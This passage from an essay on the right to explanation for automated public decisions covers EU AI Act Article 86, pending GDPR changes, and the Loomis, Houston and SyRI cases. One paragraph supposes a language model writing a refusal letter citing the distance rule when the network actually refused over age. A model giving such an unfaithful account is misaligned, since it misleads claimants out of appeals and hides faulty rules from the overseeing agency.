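The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, including systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and systems that help courts interpret facts and apply the law. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from whoever uses the system, whom the Act calls the deployer. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the company that built the model does not owe this explanation.

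A person has this right if a decision based on the output of one of these systems has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The *EU AI Act* entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it will mainly be used in cases that the GDPR does not cover because an official took a real part in the decision.

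To explain the system's role, an official could write that a model read the file and recommended refusal, and that she reviewed the recommendation before deciding. The "main elements of the decision" are harder to interpret. If they are the official's own grounds, she could add that the claimant fails the distance rule, and the letter would be complete even if the model had recommended refusal because of the claimant's age. If they include what caused the model's recommendation, the deployer needs something like the reruns in the credit example. The Act's preamble says that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which favours the more demanding reading. The Court of Justice read the GDPR in light of a similar purpose.

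The right is not limited to neural networks. The Act's definition of AI excludes simple programs that only execute rules written by people, so it probably excludes a calculation like Robodebt's. But an annex the EU added in 2026 (available on EUR-Lex) lists "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" among the technologies that official assessors may have to examine, so Article 86 will also cover some symbolic systems.

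### Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet

The same 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, make it difficult to say when Article 86 takes effect, and the difficulty comes from the dates around it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* mentions no change to the article's wording in its overview of the amendments.

Under the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with exceptions that do not include Article 86. The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, those sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter and formally already applies, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the classification rules do not apply yet.

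If a claimant is refused a benefit today, an authority using an existing high-risk system would have a good argument that it owes her no explanation under Article 86 for some years. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before Chapter III takes effect only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must in any case comply by 2 August 2030. Read literally, this transitional rule covers the whole Act except its prohibitions, so it covers Article 86 too. The claimant could cite the general date of August 2026 and argue that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", a list that exists whether or not the classification rules apply, but the transitional rule makes that argument less convincing.

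### Pending changes to the GDPR

That leaves the GDPR as the main EU source of a right to explanation for now, but it may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, which currently gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, with exceptions. The new text would instead state when such decisions are allowed. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

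Member states appear to have resisted. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups that opposed the change, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) that an early compromise draft from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, seemed to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi repeated this in a later comment on the package.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October 2026. The summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists several changes to the GDPR and does not mention Article 22. This fits EDRi's account, although a summary can't prove that the final text leaves the article unchanged. Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin only when its members have agreed their own position, according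 to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two institutions adopt a new law, Articles 15 and 22 apply as the Court interpreted them in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

One part of the Council's position could affect requests for explanations. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says that organisations could treat a request for personal data as excessive if they can show "an abusive intention", such as when a person sends many nearly identical requests solely to cause harm. An advice centre might help 200 claimants ask how a network had used their data so that the centre could compare the answers. Its purpose would be different, but the requests would look much alike, and an authority that did not want the comparison made might be tempted to refuse them.

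## Who answers for a decision whose reasons cannot be shown

Even if nobody can say why a network refused the woman of 62, it doesn't follow that the authority should stop using it. The argument against neural decision-makers moves from step 4, that networks cannot supply their operative reasons, to step 5, that they should not make public decisions. That move depends on what people need the reasons for. The usual answer is accountability, which covers four things:

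1. The claimant can contest the decision on its grounds.
2. A reviewer, such as a tribunal or an auditor, can find a mistake in it.
3. An official answers for it, which means that she has to defend it and faces consequences if she can't.
4. The agency can correct a faulty rule for everyone, including people who never complained.

A chain of reasons helps with all four. If the refusal letter cites the distance rule and a distance of 20 miles, the claimant can dispute the distance, a tribunal can check the rule, and the official knows what she has to defend. If the authority has misread the rule, it can look for every other refusal that cites that rule. Even without knowing why the network refused, a tribunal with the power to decide the claim afresh can apply the six conditions itself, but that helps only the claimants who appeal.

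Three court cases show how accountability fails when the reasons for a decision are missing. None of the courts found that the system was a neural network.

### A prison sentence and a secret score

Wisconsin prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending on scales from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

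COMPAS is not a modern machine-learning system. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, set out the formula for violent reoffending that its maker, Northpointe, has published:

$$R = -w_1A - w_2A_1 + w_3V + w_4E + w_5N$$

Here $A$ is the person's age and $A_1$ the age at first arrest. $V$, $E$ and $N$ are scores for past violence, for education and work, and for past failures to comply with supervision. Northpointe treats the weights as trade secrets, along with its method for turning questionnaire answers into those scores. With that information, Loomis's lawyer could have worked out how much each arrest added to his risk score.

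In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It pointed out that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, including the entry listing 12 earlier arrests. He could have corrected a wrong number, but he had no way to argue that the tool gave arrests too much weight.

The reviewing court had similar trouble. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, but the court approved the use of gender anyway, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem".

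The court did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must receive written warnings about the tool's weaknesses. They must also name other factors that independently support the sentence, which gives the defendant reasons he can dispute. But this also makes the score's influence harder to detect, because the written reasons have to justify the sentence without the score.

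After Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge said it "would have been exactly the same" without the COMPAS risk score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the score had received little or no weight. But at sentencing the judge had listed the risk assessment among the reasons, and people are poor at reporting what influenced them. The judge may have been right, but nobody can rerun the hearing without the score to check.

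Secrecy also makes it hard to correct the tool for everyone. Rudin and colleagues tested Northpointe's formula on data from Broward County, Florida. They looked at people with no known criminal history before their current arrest, who should have the lowest scores for their age. If the formula were right, those scores would fall in a straight line as age rises, but they fell in a curve. The researchers estimate that each extra year lowers the raw score for general reoffending by 0.056 up to about age 33, but by only 0.021 after 50.

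If the researchers are right, the published description of COMPAS is misleading. A widely reported finding by the news organisation ProPublica that COMPAS was biased against black defendants would also rest on a false assumption, that the effect of age is linear. Only Northpointe can settle whether the researchers are right. They also found people with long criminal records and low scores, and could not tell whether the scores came from typing errors, faulty calculations or the formula working as intended.

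### Teachers who could not check their ratings

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. In outline, the model compares the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the average progress across the state. The rating depends on that result divided by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

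$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{teacher's score}}{\text{standard error}}$$

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. A teacher at −2.01 therefore got a worse rating than one at −1.99, although the teachers' expert witness saw no meaningful difference between them. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered whether the school district denied teachers due process by dismissing them based on scores from SAS's software. SAS would not reveal its code to the teachers or the school district. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than any teacher had. The school district did not check the scores either, so none of its own officials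 could defend them.

Correcting a mistake was nearly as difficult. The district told teachers that changing one teacher's data would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's ratings. The judge called this "house-of-cards fragility". A teacher could be sure of her own score only if she knew that the data behind all the others were right.

That problem came from the model's design and would have remained even if SAS had published everything. A teacher would still have needed the test results of other teachers' pupils, which raises privacy questions. Even a simple calculation can therefore be hard to contest if it depends on data about thousands of people.

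The judge compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeal court had ruled for the controllers because the laboratory samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. For the same reason, he let the teachers' procedural claim go forward. He dismissed their claim that the ratings were irrational, because the US Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. A measure may therefore be easier to challenge in court because nobody can check it than because it is poor.

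The two sides settled before a final ruling. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores, set up a panel that included teachers to discuss appraisals, and pay $237,000 in legal costs.

### A risk model withheld from the judges

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes, according to the court summary *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. SyRI linked files from several public bodies and produced "risk reports" on people who might be worth investigating. The State described SyRI to The Hague District Court (2020) as a simple decision tree in which each risk indicator earned points, less likely indicators earned more, and a total below a fixed threshold produced no report. One example from the legislative history was a person who had several lock-up garages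 and registered several vehicles within a short time.

The State did not disclose the model or its indicators, even to the judges, because it feared that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore couldn't tell whether the State's description of SyRI was true. They assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, but noted that the legislation allowed it.

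The judges ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life because it contained too few safeguards. The law didn't require the authorities to tell people that SyRI had produced a report on them, so many could not have contested one. The State had used the system only in areas it classed as problem districts, and the judges could not establish whether the system also singled out poor people or immigrants because they had not seen its indicators. A human analyst looked for false alarms before a report went out, but the judges did not think this was enough, since nobody outside could see how the analyst made the final selection.

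The fear of evasion is reasonable, and few tax offices publish everything that makes them suspicious. But it is a poor reason to withhold the model from a court, which could examine it in confidence. The EU's Court of Justice later required this for trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

In all three cases somebody chose to hide the method, and in Houston the model's design added to the difficulty. These cases support a rule against secret systems more directly than a rule against neural ones. Being able to run a neural network would help a claimant more than seeing its weights. If Northpointe had let Loomis's lawyer run COMPAS with six arrests instead of 12, the lawyer would have learned how much the other six affected the score, whatever kind of model COMPAS used. In that respect, a neural network that claimants can run is easier to challenge than a secret decision tree.

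### The official who signs

The usual remedy is to have a person approve each decision. In French law, the official's signature counts even if the official did little else. Guglielmi (2023), in *The Contentious Issues of Governance by Algorithms*, explains that courts treat the public authority as the author of a decision based on an algorithm. He calls this a legal fiction, because a private company usually supplies the software. He describes the choices its programmers make in coding the law as hidden "microstandards". The fiction is useful because it gives the claimant someone to sue and prevents the authority from blaming its supplier. But the official who signs may still not know why the software reached its result.

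Whether the official's signature adds anything depends on what she can check. If a network recommends refusing the woman of 62, the official can go through the six conditions in a few minutes and find the distance rule herself, which gives her a reason of her own that she can defend. She can't check a COMPAS score this way because she doesn't know the weights. To check a finding that someone is not of good character, she would have to read the whole file and form her own view, which takes about as long as deciding without the network.

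Evidence on whether officials defer to automated advice is mixed. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands with about 2,850 people, many of them civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than identical advice from a human expert. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but people may still accept advice from either source without checking it.

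People making decisions at work can also face pressure that an experiment leaves out. The Houston school district argued that a hearing officer was free to ignore a teacher's score. The judge replied that it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer would do so, given the district's target for removing low scorers. The district also assessed its principals on whether it met that target. The teachers alleged that supervisors had to align their ratings of classroom teaching with the scores, which the district denied. If the teachers were right, these ratings looked like independent human judgments but partly reflected the model's scores.

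In France, the Defender of Rights' *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024) notes doubts about how much people really contribute to decisions that the administration calls "partially automated". The Defender, a public body that handles complaints about public services, has received few complaints about this. It suggests that people object to outcomes instead because they can't see how the administration reached them.

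Some agencies expect staff to overrule the software sometimes. Wisconsin's corrections department, for example, predicts that its staff will disagree with COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases. That rate alone is weak evidence of how well staff check the software, so the authority needs to know how many of the software's mistakes they catch. If a network proposes 1,000 refusals and 50 are wrong, an official who overruled 100 at random would reach the 10 per cent, but on average she would catch only five of the mistakes and reverse 95 correct refusals.

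### Explanations that discourage appeals

Explanations affect what claimants do as well as what they know. In 2026, researchers in Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* gives these averages on seven-point scales:

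| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached the result) |

The researchers found that explanations worked mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. The participants had only imagined the case and had no way to check what they read. If the effect comes from feeling respected, a fluent but false explanation might lower the intention to appeal as much as a true one. The press release mentions no test of false explanations.

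An unfaithful explanation can do more harm than no explanation. Suppose a network refuses a claimant because of her age, and a language model writes her a courteous letter citing the distance rule instead. If the letter persuades her not to appeal, she loses her chance to contest the decision. The authority is also less likely to learn that its network uses age, since appeals are one of the main ways agencies discover faulty rules, and this harms other people refused because of their age.

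Fewer appeals can be a good sign. The woman of 62 would lose an appeal because the distance rule does exclude her, so a clear letter could save her the trouble. A good explanation should encourage people to appeal if they have a case and discourage them if they don't. Researchers could test for this by giving some participants a correct decision and others a wrong one, each with the explanation a real system produced for it. If the intention to appeal fell equally in both groups, the explanations would be reassuring people without helping them tell whether the decision was right.

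### Simpler models, existing law or a ban

Those who agree that missing reasons are a problem disagree about the remedy. Rudin and colleagues would replace secret and complicated models with ones that people can read. They cite research in which simple models based on age and the number of past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as black-box machine learning. A judge could memorise some of these models and work out the score without a calculator. If so, courts would lose no accuracy by demanding transparency. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) adds that risk assessments have already reduced costs, racial disparity or imprisonment in some places, so abandoning them could do harm.

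The case for readable models is strong for predictions from a short list of facts. It's much weaker for a system that has to read a claimant's letters, because no model simple enough to memorise could read them. A readable model also doesn't guarantee a legally acceptable reason. Suppose a score rises because a defendant is 21 and has three earlier arrests. Everyone can see why the score is high, and the defendant can check the arrests and argue about whether his age should count. But whether someone should serve longer because he is young is a question about the purposes of punishment, and nobody can answer it from the formula.

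Cary Coglianese and David Lehr think existing law can cope with machine learning. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), they argue that US agencies can use it without violating the rules on delegation, due process, discrimination or transparency, as long as people set its goals and supervise it. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), they distinguish letting the public see inside government from explaining why government acted. They think an agency can adequately explain a decision by stating what it designed an algorithm to achieve and showing that the algorithm works, even if nobody can describe how it combines the facts.

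Due process in the United States supports them to some extent, because courts weigh the risk of error against the burden of further safeguards. If a network makes fewer mistakes than officials do, requiring officials to decide would harm more claimants. Sarid and Ben-Zvi would reply that citing a low error rate is like the administrator's explaining how carefully she avoids bias but not why she refused the claim.

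There is also a practical reply, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 500 claimants out of 10,000, and a network wrongly refuses only 200. The officials' letters give real grounds, so 60 per cent of their victims appeal successfully. The network's letters don't, and only 10 per cent of its victims succeed:

$$500\times(1-0.6)=200,\qquad 200\times(1-0.1)=180$$

The network still does better, but its lead has shrunk from 300 claimants to 20. An agency that compares only the first decisions will overestimate the benefit of switching. An even more accurate network might still bring a large benefit, so Coglianese and Lehr's position depends on figures that agencies would have to collect. Their position also doesn't support a system like Houston's, whose owner let nobody check the results.

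Others would keep machines out of certain decisions. France's 1978 data protection law prohibited fully automated individual decisions in public services. According to the Defender of Rights, parliament has since relaxed this for the administration, but the prohibition still covers court decisions that involve "an assessment of a person's behaviour". Loomis's case is a good argument for such a prohibition. Once a judge has seen a score, nobody can be sure what the sentence would have been without it, and the defendant has more at stake than most people claiming a benefit.

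But a ban is hard to enforce when people use AI quietly. In October 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, disclosed that their staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity to help draft court orders. Both orders contained serious errors, and the judges had withdrawn them after lawyers in the cases noticed. Accountability worked fairly well here because the errors were visible and a named judge had to explain them. Nobody would have noticed a draft that contained no false statements but nudged the judge towards one side.

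### What different uses need

The force of step 5 varies with the use, because some uses need all four parts of accountability for every person affected and others don't:

| Use | How a person contests it | How a reviewer finds errors | Who answers | How the agency corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | No individual decision to contest | Compares forecasts with what happened | The manager who relied on it | Adjusts or replaces the model |
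| Selecting files for inspection | Disputes the findings of the inspection | Examines the criteria and compares with random checks | The head of the inspectorate | Changes the criteria |
| Deciding a claim | Disputes the grounds of the decision | Checks the law, the facts and their connection | The official or authority that decides | Reopens similar cases |
| Drafting a regulation | Comments on the draft or challenges the rule in court | Reads the text and the evidence for it | The minister or agency that adopts it | Amends the text |

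Suppose a network forecasts 4,000 claims for the hospital benefit in January, and 5,200 arrive. The authority will have too few staff, but everyone can see that the forecast was wrong, and no claimant's entitlement depended on it. The lack of reasons for the forecast is inconvenient for the planners, but it is hardly an objection to using the network.

Selecting files for inspection is a harder case. An inspectorate that picks people at random has no reason for choosing one person over another, and most people would consider that fair, so a lack of reasons is not enough to rule out using a network. The stronger objection is that a network may select people on bad grounds, such as where their parents were born, and an inspection is a burden even for someone who has done nothing wrong. The Hague District Court distinguished SyRI from earlier Dutch cases in which authorities had used limited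 data and objective criteria, but it did not condemn risk profiles as such.

An inspectorate could use the lottery to check the network. If it chose one file in ten at random and the rest with the network, it could compare how often each method found fraud. The random files would also reveal kinds of fraud that the network misses, and whether it selects some groups more often than their rate of fraud justifies. An independent auditor could do all this without understanding the network's weights or publishing anything that would help people evade detection.

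Missing reasons matter most when an authority decides claims, and they matter more for refusals than for grants, because a claimant who receives the benefit has nothing to contest. An authority could let a network approve claims by itself and send every proposed refusal to an official, who would need to find her own ground for refusing. Auditors would check a sample of the approvals, because wrong ones cost public money and the claimant may later have to repay it. This works for the hospital benefit, where the official can apply the six conditions. For a test like good character, she might simply accept the proposed refusal and look for facts to support it.

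How a text was produced matters least when the text is a regulation, because a claimant can read the finished rule and a court can ask whether the agency's evidence supports it. Governments are already moving towards drafting with language models. According to the Defender of Rights, by 2024 France had one language model that summarised proposed amendments to bills and another, Albert, that helped officials answer questions from the public. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini.

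The danger is that nobody at the agency will think about the choices in the draft. Suppose a model drafts the hospital scheme and writes that officials must measure the 50 miles in a straight line, because many rules in its training data do so. That phrase would exclude the man who lives 53 miles away by road and whose wife is an out-patient, along with everyone in his position. He could see why he lost and ask the authority to justify the phrase. An official who had approved the draft without noticing the phrase would have to invent a reason afterwards. If she had to defend each such choice in a written sentence before the rule took effect, she would at least have to notice it.
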